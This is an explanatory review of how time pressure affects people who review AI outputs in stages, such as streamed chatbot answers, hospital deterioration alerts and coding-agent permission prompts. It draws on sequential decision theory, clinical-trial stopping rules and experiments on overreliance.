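# Time pressure and decision quality in the human review of staged AI outputs

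## What is staged review, and what makes an approval premature?

In staged review, a person checks an AI output before it is final, as it arrives in parts or in successive versions. The reviewer sees what has arrived so far and then lets it take effect, stops it, or looks further before choosing. Human review matters because the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard and vendors tell their users to check what their systems produce, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

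Suppose a system administrator asks a chatbot how to free disk space on a server. The answer streams, appearing on the screen as the model writes it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that nearly all chatbots stream by default because it lets answers start sooner. The third line contains a command that deletes old logs, and she runs it. The tenth line, which appears after the logs are gone, warns against using the command on machines that must keep audit records. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* cautions developers who moderate streamed text that a partial answer can be harder to evaluate than a whole one, and the same caution applies to the administrator.

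At Kaiser Permanente Northern California's 21 hospitals, a statistical model estimates which patients on ordinary wards are likely to deteriorate, up to 12 hours ahead. Healthcare Innovation's *Kaiser Predictive Analytics Tool Reduces Hospital Mortality, Study Finds* reports that the software rescans patient records every hour. Specially trained nurses watch the hourly scores from a remote dashboard. When a score crosses the threshold, a nurse reads the patient's chart and decides whether to alert the hospital's rapid response nurse, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

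A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. When a developer asks for a library upgrade, the agent submits a plan, she approves it, and the agent then requests permission for each command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long requested approval by default before it ran commands or changed files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Manual approval remains available and is the fallback. Requesting approval for single commands or calls is still the usual pattern among the 15 systems that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares.

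*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that found four forms of agent oversight: control in advance, co-planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. Staged review includes only co-planning and real-time monitoring. It excludes control in advance because limits set beforehand affect which requests reach the developer, and it excludes review afterwards because that comes too late to stop a command.

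### Two kinds of staging

Each new hospital score is an updated estimate of the same risk. The three o'clock score replaces the two o'clock score, which the nurse then needs only to see the trend. Stanford Hospital updated its scores more often. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a model there that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100, and alerted the patient's nurse and physician at a score of 65. The hospital chose 65 after a validation study found a precision of 20% at that threshold. Roughly four in five of the patients above it did not go on to need escalated care in the period the model covers, so the nurse and physician still have to do most of the work of judging whether a patient needs it.

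Each command in the agent's action sequence needs its own decision. A developer who approves the installation of a package has not approved the deletion of a folder. Approving the agent's plan does not approve the commands either, because the agent has yet to write them. Even experienced developers tend to forget this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

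A streamed answer has features of both an updated estimate and an action sequence. Like an updated estimate, it involves one question and usually one decision at the end, but later text adds to the earlier text instead of replacing it. A reader who carries out the steps as they appear, as the administrator did, is in effect working through an action sequence without permission prompts.

The distinction matters because evidence about one kind of staging may not hold for the other. The nurse gets new information by waiting, since the next score arrives whether or not she does anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that a permission request pauses the agent until the person decides, so the next stage does not arrive while a developer waits. To learn more, the developer has to open the script, ask what the command is for, or try it on a copy. An experiment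 in which people gained by waiting for one more forecast is therefore no reason to think that a developer gains by leaving a prompt unanswered.

Mistakes also differ in how long they last. The next hour's score can correct a bad one if nobody has acted on it yet, but a deletion remains in effect, and later commands build on it. Careful reading of the finished code can't make up for a careless approval along the way because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in that code. Finally, an action sequence may present one person with dozens of different requests, which can lead to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as similar prompts pile up. Some findings probably carry over, such as that people with less time read less, but this has to be shown for each case.

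### Choices, outcomes and the trouble with approval rates

At each stage the reviewer can approve (let the output take effect), halt (stop it) or wait (see more before deciding). In the hospital, approving means passing the alert on and halting means dismissing it. In practice, some agents offer only "allow" and "deny", while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, adds "edit", which amounts to halting one command and approving another in its place. Neither design has a button for waiting, so the reviewer waits by not answering.

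Waiting only postpones the outcome. Once the reviewer decides, every output falls into one of four cells. The table shows counts for a hypothetical reviewer who has handled 1,000 requests, 1% of which were faulty.

| | Approved | Halted |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound output** (990) | Correct approval: 970 | False halt: 20 |
| **Faulty output** (10) | Missed fault: 4 | Catch: 6 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops, here 6 of 10, or 60%. A false halt occurs when the reviewer stops a sound output, and this reviewer's false-halt rate is 20 of 990, or about 2%. The two rates are useful because they have different denominators, so neither depends on how many of the outputs were faulty.

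The approval rate does depend on it. This reviewer approved 974 requests, or 97.4%, which is not by itself a sign of rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer, who caught every fault and made no false halts, would have approved 99%. A reviewer who halted ten requests at random without reading any would also have approved 99%, with an expected catch rate of 1%, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well someone reviewed. The share of correct decisions is hardly a better guide. Someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, while the reviewer in the table, who stopped six faulty requests, is right 97.6% of the time. Which of the two an organisation should prefer depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false halt.

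Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate to suggest that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans they see. They may read plans more closely, or plans may be wrong more often or depend more on taste. The percentages alone don't show which of these explanations is correct.

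Experimenters can test whether approvals are premature by using a fault they know is present. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them refused it. This 13.6% catch rate supports the company's suspicion far better than the 97% figure does. However, the testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own at stake, the company was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval, and its announcement gives no false-halt rate for the testers.

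The missing rate matters because a reviewer can raise her catch rate by becoming more suspicious. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that this vocabulary comes from, therefore separates sensitivity (how well someone tells faulty work from sound work) from the decision criterion (how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects). In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and attached increasingly detailed accounts of the checks that had supposedly produced each one. Catch rates stayed between 99% and 100%, but in the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations that it rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Catch rates alone would not have revealed this effect. Because the auditors were machines, the figures are no guide to how people behave.

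A fault can get through review even when the reviewer notices it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and distinguishes it from intervention, which requires the opportunity, the ability and the means to stop or change what a system does. A reviewer who notices a bad command a second after pressing "allow" has succeeded at monitoring but failed to intervene.

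### Where time pressure comes from

A reviewer is under time pressure when she has less time than she would otherwise take. The pressure may come from a deadline, harm from delay or a queue, and the hospital program has all three.

Rapid response nurses have a three-hour deadline to act on an alert, and AHRQ reports that the hospitals check this against the patient's record. A decision after two hours meets the deadline just as well as one after ten minutes, but the patient's condition may worsen with each hour without treatment. Nurses also have other patients' alerts to review. The dashboard covers all 21 hospitals around the clock, and Kaiser Permanente reports more than 16,000 alerts a year. That averages about 44 a day, which is not a huge number, but they may arrive unevenly. When alerts queue, spending longer on one patient's chart delays the next patient, and the chart being reviewed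 doesn't show that delay.

The developer faces a different mix of pressures. She usually has no formal deadline for a permission request, but the agent sits idle until she answers, which holds up her own work. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the same person wants the task done and is supposed to oversee it. Her queue can also be far longer than the nurse's, since Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Laboratory studies that put a countdown on the screen create a deadline, so it takes a further argument to apply their results to someone who could spend all afternoon on one command but has sixty more to get through.

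### Speed, confidence and accuracy

Speed, confidence and accuracy can vary separately, so the time a decision takes doesn't show how confident or careful the reviewer was. Speed is how long the reviewer takes, confidence is how sure she feels, and accuracy is whether she makes the right decision about the output. An expert may correctly recognise a harmless command in half a second, while another reviewer may study a prompt for two minutes and learn nothing because it lacks the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

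An answer can also seem better or worse without any change in its accuracy. In a French government service where visitors compare anonymous chatbot answers, Chen and colleagues found that the same stored texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they streamed onto the screen and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the texts incorrect more often in the instant version. Voters were choosing between two answers, not rating their confidence, so the results show only that perceived quality can change when the content does not.

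For the same reason, a supervisor learns less from review times than she might hope. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate holds steady. This may be a sign that attention is waning, but it may also mean that the reviewer has become faster with practice. They also suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, which measures accuracy directly.

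### Overreliance, automation bias and premature approval

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, which puts it in the "missed fault" cell. One possible cause is automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, but there are others. The developer who approves `python3 setup.py` without knowing what the script contains may not have undue faith in machines. She may have approved it because she had no better information. Counting missed faults therefore measures overreliance but does not identify its cause.

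An approval is premature, regardless of how the case turned out, if the expected benefit of further checking still outweighed the time and effort involved when the reviewer made the decision. That benefit depends on how likely a fault was, how likely the check was to find it, and how much harm a halt would have prevented.

Suppose the script comes from a stranger's repository and would take twenty seconds to open. The developer approves it without looking, and it turns out to be harmless. Her approval was premature, but she did not overrely on the AI, because the output was sound. Suppose instead that a colleague reads the script, checks the packages it installs and runs it on a copy before approving it. The script then wipes a folder because of a rare fault that no practical check would have revealed. This counts as overreliance because he accepted a faulty output, but his approval was not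 premature. Judging the two by results would wrongly favor the developer who did not check.

Reviewers can also check too much. A reviewer who investigates every request to list the files in a folder could use that time better elsewhere. Extra checking is harder to justify under time pressure. When sixty requests are waiting, a minute spent on one takes time from the rest, and a quick approval may be the best the reviewer can do. In that case, whoever assigned sixty requests to one person made the poor decision.

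Prematurity is harder to measure than overreliance. Counting cases of overreliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong. To call an approval premature, an experimenter must also estimate two things that a log of approvals doesn't contain: what another minute of checking would probably have turned up, and what that minute was worth to the reviewer.

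## When is it right to decide now, and when to wait for the next stage?

Waiting makes sense only if the next stage might change the reviewer's decision and the change would save more than the delay loses. Reviewers can calculate this using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of being faulty. Approving a faulty output loses 100 units, which could be dollars or minutes of work. Halting a sound one loses 10, and correct decisions lose nothing.

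A reviewer who approves now expects to lose 0.10 × 100 = 10. If she halts, she expects to lose 0.90 × 10 = 9. Halting is slightly better, so her expected loss from deciding now is at least 9.

The next stage will include a check that flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such outputs, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, so the check flags 80 faulty outputs and 90 sound ones. The probability that a flagged output is faulty is therefore 80/170, or 0.47. Of the 830 unflagged outputs, 20 are faulty, a probability of 0.024. The reviewer should halt the flagged outputs and approve the rest. She then loses 900 by halting 90 sound outputs and 2,000 by approving 20 faulty ones. Her average loss is 2.9 per output, compared with 9 if she decides now, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself adds a loss of less than 6.1 per output.

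Time pressure can justify a quick decision without justifying a quick approval. If a deadline makes the loss from delay 7, the total loss from waiting is 9.9, and the reviewer should decide at once. In this example she should halt, because approving at once carries a loss of 10, more than waiting.

Approving and halting have the same expected loss when the probability of a fault is 10/110, about 9.1%. Information is worth most near this break-even point. If 5% of outputs are faulty, the same check is worth about 3. At 30%, it is worth only 0.3, because a clean result still leaves an 8.7% chance of a fault, which makes approving barely better than halting. At 1%, it is worth nothing, because the reviewer would approve even a flagged output, which would have only a 7.5% chance of being faulty.

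### What a second check adds

If the stage after that reruns the same check on the same text and always gives the same result, the probabilities stay at 0.47 and 0.024, the decisions don't change, and any delay is a pure loss. Similarly, a coding agent that runs the tests once and reports "all tests pass" in three messages has supplied one piece of evidence.

An independent second check with the same error rates adds some value, but less than the first. After a clean first result, it is worth about 0.95. After a flag, it is worth nothing by itself, because even a clean second result leaves a 16% chance of a fault, which is above break-even. Two clean results after the flag would lower that chance to 4% and justify approval, so two more checks are together worth about 2.4. A reviewer who looks only one stage ahead can therefore stop too soon.

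### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US Navy was comparing projectile designs by firing them in pairs a fixed number of times. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, since an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Friedman and Allen Wallis, then government statisticians, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out what statisticians now call the sequential probability ratio test.

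The reviewer keeps a running score, the accumulated log-likelihood ratio, which starts at zero. For each new result, she divides its probability if the output is faulty by its probability if the output is sound, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. With the check above, a flag adds ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 and a clean result adds ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50. She halts when the score reaches an upper threshold, approves when it reaches a lower one, and looks again if it is between the two.

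The thresholds depend on the error rates she will tolerate. If α is the tolerated rate of false halts and β the tolerated rate of missed faults, Wald's approximations put the halt threshold at ln((1 − β)/α) and the approval threshold at ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 5% and β at 10%, these are 2.89 and −2.25, so two flags in a row lead to a halt and two clean results lead to approval. Tolerating fewer missed faults delays approval but has little effect on how quickly she halts. If she tolerates missing only 1% of faults, the approval threshold drops to −4.55, and she needs four clean results because three total only −4.51. The halt threshold barely changes, and two flags still suffice.

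Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof covers a choice between two fully specified alternatives, and an individual case may still need many observations. Wald's approximate stopping thresholds also tend to keep error rates below their targets. When QuantEcon simulated the test with target error rates of 5% and 10%, using two alternatives that were easy to tell apart, the test stopped after 1.59 observations on average, with actual error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%.

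A reviewer who knows how much loss her errors cause can instead set thresholds on the probability of a fault. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that the result is again Wald's test. If the loss from a missed fault rises, both thresholds move down, so she needs stronger evidence of soundness before approving and weaker evidence of a fault before halting. If the loss from waiting rises, the thresholds move closer together. When waiting for one more check of the kind above causes a loss of 1, she should wait if the probability of a fault is between 2.5% and 28%. At a loss of 5, she should wait only between 7.4% and 14%, and above a loss of about 6.4 she should never wait. QuantEcon also gives a ceiling that applies even to a perfect check. With these losses from errors, no check is worth waiting for once the loss from waiting for it reaches 100 × 10/110,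 or 9.09.

### Why thresholds fall as a deadline approaches

Without a deadline, the thresholds stay constant. A reviewer who puts the chance of a fault at 20% after three stages has the same prospects as one who reaches 20% after thirty. A deadline changes this because it limits how many more checks she can see.

Working backwards from the last moment gives the best thresholds. When no checks remain, the reviewer must approve below 9.1% and halt above it. With one check left, she compares deciding now with seeing that check and then deciding. With two left, she compares deciding now with waiting for the next check, which leaves her with one, and so on. The table gives the resulting thresholds for independent checks like the one above, with a penalty of 1 for waiting for each.

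| Checks still available | Approve if the chance of a fault is below | Halt if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 54% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

An output that has been flagged once has a 47% chance of being faulty. With the same evidence, the reviewer should wait if she can still see two more checks, but halt if she can see only one. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a coast now or wait for the next hurricane forecast faces a similar choice, since each time she waits, fewer forecasts remain.

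Frazier and Yu proved a general version of this result in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*. In their model, each unit of time carries a penalty, and the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. The decision-maker may not know exactly when the deadline will come. They showed that the range in which she should wait can only shrink over time, and that it eventually vanishes if a deadline is certain to come. Uncertainty about the deadline makes the range shrink earlier, because she must allow for being cut off.

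Frazier and Yu's proof relies on the assumption that a deadline becomes steadily more imminent the longer it hasn't arrived. This isn't true if a supervisor will call either in two minutes or not until the evening, because the pressure eases once the two minutes have passed. Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline is independent of the evidence. That is doubtful on a hospital ward, where the patients who most need help may also have the least time.

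A deadline is not by itself a reason to decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a tester who is rewarded for rejecting a hypothesis by a fixed time, with no extra reward for doing so sooner, and who must keep false alarms below a set rate. For normally distributed measurements, the best test uses all the data and never rejects before the deadline. With yes-or-no observations, the best test can stop earlier if the results so far already guarantee the outcome. So a nurse with three hours to answer an alert would gain nothing by answering early if the patient could not get worse in the meantime and no other alerts were waiting.

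### Drift-diffusion: how people accumulate evidence

The drift-diffusion model uses nearly the same mathematics as Wald's test, but it describes how people decide rather than prescribing how they should. It represents a person's accumulated evidence as a point that moves between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person answers when the point reaches either one. The drift is the point's average speed toward the correct boundary, and the diffusion is the random movement around that average. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, call this kind of accumulation to a boundary the most widely used account of decision-making.

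The model lets us interpret speed and errors together. Someone who is slow and accurate probably has boundaries that are far apart, which means she demands a lot of evidence, while someone who is slow and often wrong probably has a low drift, which means the evidence she takes in is poor. Under time pressure, a reviewer may make more errors because she settles for less evidence or because she reads less carefully and gets worse evidence. More time might immediately help a reviewer who settles for less evidence, whereas one who reads less carefully may need a prompt that shows what the script contains.

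Researchers disagree about whether people's boundaries stay fixed or move closer together during a decision. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* lists several studies in favour of collapsing boundaries and one prominent paper against, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on the shape of the collapse. Moving boundaries can be optimal even without a deadline. Malhotra and colleagues derived them from uncertainty about difficulty alone. The intuition is that if someone has looked for a long time and still can't tell, the case is probably hard, and looking further will teach her little.

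Frazier and Yu predict that people who are less sure how much time is left will answer earlier and less accurately. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* reports a compatible result from simulations of ideal decision-makers. The best thresholds nearly met at the deadline, and they began to fall sooner when the deadline was short or the sense of time was poor. This work concerns simple choices between two answers, in which evidence keeps arriving as long as the person watches. That fits the nurse's hourly scores better than the developer's permission prompts, which bring no new evidence while she waits.

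### Approving at the first stage that looks fine

A reviewer may follow a simpler rule and approve an output the first time it looks fine. Suppose a faulty output has an independent 10% chance of looking fine at each of five stages. The chance that it looks bad at all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the reviewer will approve the other 41% of faulty outputs, even though each look has a 90% chance of catching the fault.

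The figure depends on how the stages are related. If each fault looks fine either at every stage or at none, only 10% get through, because the later stages repeat the first. Intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and never look fine, while the other half are subtle and have a 20% chance of looking fine at each stage. The average is still 10% per stage, but 34% of faults look fine at least once in five stages and get through. The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who halts at the first bad sign. If each stage independently gives a false alarm on 10% of sound outputs, she will stop 41% of them within five stages.

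Wald's running score corrects the error of ignoring earlier stages. Suppose sound outputs look fine at 90% of stages and faulty ones at 10%. A reviewer could approve an output once its fine stages outnumber its bad ones by two, and halt it once the bad outnumber the fine by two. She would decide after 2.4 stages on average, approving 1.2% of faulty outputs and halting 1.2% of sound ones. An output that looked bad four times and then fine would not reach her approval threshold.

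A reviewer should not treat two stages as separate evidence when the later one already includes the earlier one. A new hospital score that draws on the patient's whole record includes most of the evidence behind the previous score, so counting both would make the reviewer too confident.

Medical statisticians call this problem repeated significance testing. Declaring a useless drug effective is like approving a faulty output. If researchers test once at the usual 5% significance level, 5% of trials of a drug that does nothing will falsely show either benefit or harm. If they test repeatedly as data come in and stop at the first significant result, the rate rises. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023) gives 8.3% for two equally spaced looks at the data, 14.2% for five and 24.8% for twenty. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. The rate for five looks is lower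 than the 22.6% expected from independent tests because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones.

Group-sequential designs solve this by raising the bar at each planned look so that the overall error rate stays at 5%. The bar is a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the observed effect differs from zero, and a single test needs 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, the University of Washington gives these boundaries:

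| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. This makes it fairly easy to stop early, but at the final look a result of 2.2 fails, though it would pass an ordinary test. The boundary also requires larger trials. In an example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a design with one look needs 168 patients, while a design with five looks and Pocock's boundary may need up to 200 to detect the same effect equally often. *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a SAS software manual, says Pocock himself did not recommend his boundary for stopping early to declare success, because the early evidence might not persuade anyone.

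O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires very strong evidence at the first look and nearly ordinary evidence at the last. With five equally spaced looks, the z-score needed to stop at each one is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number. Measured on the running total of the data instead of the z-score, the boundary is flat, much as Wald's thresholds are, so its fall does not reflect urgency. An overwhelming result can still cross the boundary early. In a trial of the drug AZT to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, 13 infants in the treated group and 40 in the placebo group were infected after 363 of a planned 636 births. That gave a z-score of 4.03, well above the 2.796 that O'Brien–Fleming requires at the halfway point of a trial with two equally spaced looks.

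These numbers do not transfer directly to a reviewer, whose impression that a plan looks fine has no z-score. Two lessons probably do carry over: early approval needs stronger evidence than late approval, and whoever sets the bar should do so before the first look, as an organisation can by writing its halt criteria in advance. Early approvals are also likely to be too favourable. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect of a treatment was 0.35, but trials that reached significance under a Pocock boundary estimated it at 0.53 on average. This happens because a trial is more likely to stop when its results look better than the treatment really is. A reviewer who approves an output when it looks good will tend to overrate it for the same reason.

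### When the reviewer can undo one decision but not the other

Often only approval is final, although the opening example treats halting as final too. A developer who halts a deletion can run it tomorrow, but if she approves it and has no backup, the files are gone. If she can lift the halt after the next stage, halting is in effect waiting, and the only drawbacks are the delay and the trouble of restarting. Irreversible approval therefore has to be better than stopping now and looking again, not just better than a permanent halt.

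Making approval reversible can turn immediate approval from the worst choice into the best. In the earlier example where the deadline adds 7 units of loss to waiting, the reviewer could approve now, let the output take effect, and undo it if the next stage raises a flag. Undoing a faulty output still leaves a loss of 20 units instead of 100, and undoing a sound one causes the usual loss of 10. Her expected loss is 0.08 × 20 for faults that the next stage flags, 0.02 × 100 for faults that it misses, and 0.09 × 10 for sound outputs that she undoes by mistake. The total is 4.5, compared with 9 for halting and 9.9 for waiting.

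In the hospital, by contrast, dismissing a genuine alert may do more harm than passing on a false one. A false alert wastes a colleague's time, but if the nurse dismisses a genuine one, a patient may go untreated, and the next hour's score may come too late to repair that. Suppose the wrong dismissal does ten times as much harm. She should then pass on any alert unless she is at least 91% sure that it is false. At the 20% precision that Stanford's validation study found, an alert has an 80% chance of being false, so she should pass it on. A general instruction to be slow to approve would be wrong for her.

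### When nobody knows the error rates

The calculations so far have used known probabilities, but a real reviewer seldom knows how often the AI is wrong or how often her check would reveal it, and some wrong guesses do more harm than others. If the true fault rate is 10% but she believes it is 1%, she approves outright, and her expected loss is 10 instead of 2.9 plus the loss from delay. If the true rate is 1% but she believes it is 10%, she waits for the check and halts what it flags, and her expected loss is 1.19 plus the loss from delay instead of 1. With these figures, overestimating the fault rate is safer as long as delay does little harm. That advantage can disappear if delay does a lot of harm or if there are thousands of harmless requests.

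Planting known faults gives a rough estimate of a check's catch rate. If the check flags 8 of 10 planted faults, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. Over that range, the value of waiting in the opening example would be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.8. If the loss from delay is 5, the reviewer still can't tell whether to wait. More planted faults would narrow the range, but only for faults like the planted ones, and the estimate can go out of date when the vendor updates the model.

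Dependence between stages is harder still to estimate. If each of five stages catches 90% of faults, approving an output the first time it looks fine could let through 10% of faulty outputs if every stage misses the same ones, or 41% if the stages miss them independently. To find out, someone would need to follow the same faulty outputs through all five stages and record which ones looked fine more than once.

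## What does time pressure do to people who check AI outputs?

People under time pressure look at less before they decide, and in several experiments they also agreed with the AI more often. The evidence is less clear on whether they accept more wrong answers. One experiment found a large rise in overreliance, while others found no change or a change too small to distinguish from chance. In most of these experiments, a person gets one recommendation about one case, which is closer to the nurse's work than the developer's. None of the experiments involved streamed answers or an agent carrying out commands.

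### Advice before or after the reviewer's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had online participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for working out the best medicine. A second medicine also worked, but it treated fewer symptoms and earned half marks. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. One group saw this advice along with the puzzle, and another saw it only after answering and could then revise. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of all three arrangements.

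The researchers created time pressure with two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. People who had answered on their own got another 20 seconds to revise. The timers only encouraged speed, since participants could keep working after a puzzle's countdown reached zero.

The main prediction was that people who saw the advice first would overrely on it more under time pressure, meaning they would more often give the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. (The p-value was 0.13, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 13% of the time if timers had no effect. Researchers usually want less than 5%.) The comparison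 was also flawed because people kept up their speed after the timers disappeared, so the later untimed blocks no longer measured how they would have worked without pressure.

The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people one 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without timers first, then the result with them.

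| AI advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before own answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

This time the prediction held. Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came first (p = 0.008). The rise was smaller when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers call it marginal.

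Yet the average score of the advice-first group fell by only 3 points. Only 40% of the recommendations were faulty, and half of those were second-best options that earned half marks. If the extra overreliance fell evenly on wrong and second-best advice, it could have lowered the score by at most about 5 points. People without AI lost 15 points under the same timers. The advice therefore protected hurried people's accuracy even though they rejected fewer of its faults, so a supervisor who tracked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the extra overreliance.

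The researchers also predicted that people in the mixed group, who saw advice less often, would rely on it more when it came first. They did, but only when there was no timer. The researchers suspect that time pressure had already increased reliance.

People who overrelied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers. The half who overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and the people who had no AI. With timers, the other half did no better than the AI alone. The difference may reflect skill rather than trust, because people who are good at the puzzles have less reason to accept the AI's answers. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely. Overreliers also seemed to answer faster, but the paper reports a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008, which can't both be right in a sample of fewer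 than 140 people.

On hard puzzles with timers, overreliers in the mixed group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it (a simple form of cognitive forcing). This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Two papers analyse the same experiment: *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), and *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024). Twenty-eight pathology professionals, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after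 7.5 seconds, though participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

The agreement score measures how far an expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. An expert who moved from 40% to 50% after the AI estimated 60% would score 0.5. Average agreement was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.005).

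However, the score can count a move away from the AI as agreement with it. An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI's 60% and then said 30% still scores 0.25. Because the experts gave their two estimates two weeks apart, ordinary inconsistency also counts as agreement. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so some of the rise may be noise.

The other differences are weaker still:

- **Confidence** averaged 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a decrease, but they did not test it, and it is too small to mean much.
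- **Errors without AI** averaged 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. This passed a one-sided test (p = 0.045), but an analysis that included the AI-assisted round found no reliable effect of time pressure (p = 0.19).
- **Errors with AI** averaged 11.7 and 12.2 points, which is not a significant difference.

In the second paper, Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for DNA sequencing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (7%) without the countdown and the same number with it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. They conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

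### More agreement, but not clearly more accepted errors

A more recent experiment shows that people can follow an AI more often without trusting it more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the photos showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

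Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after ten seconds, a reliable difference. But the reported averages imply that their first answers were also wrong more often after the shorter look, about 37% of the time compared with 32%. People who make more mistakes will disagree more often with a system that is nearly always right, so they have more occasions to switch. That could account for much of the extra switching, even if people gave the system's verdict the same weight in both conditions.

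It is unclear whether they also accepted more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers by a relative 31% after a ten-second look and 44% after a two-second look. The difference between the time limits was not significant (p = 0.29), but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. An earlier version with an easier test found the same general pattern and no significant effects. Participants also overruled the system when it was right. Their final answers were correct 79% of the time, well below the accuracy of always accepting its verdict.

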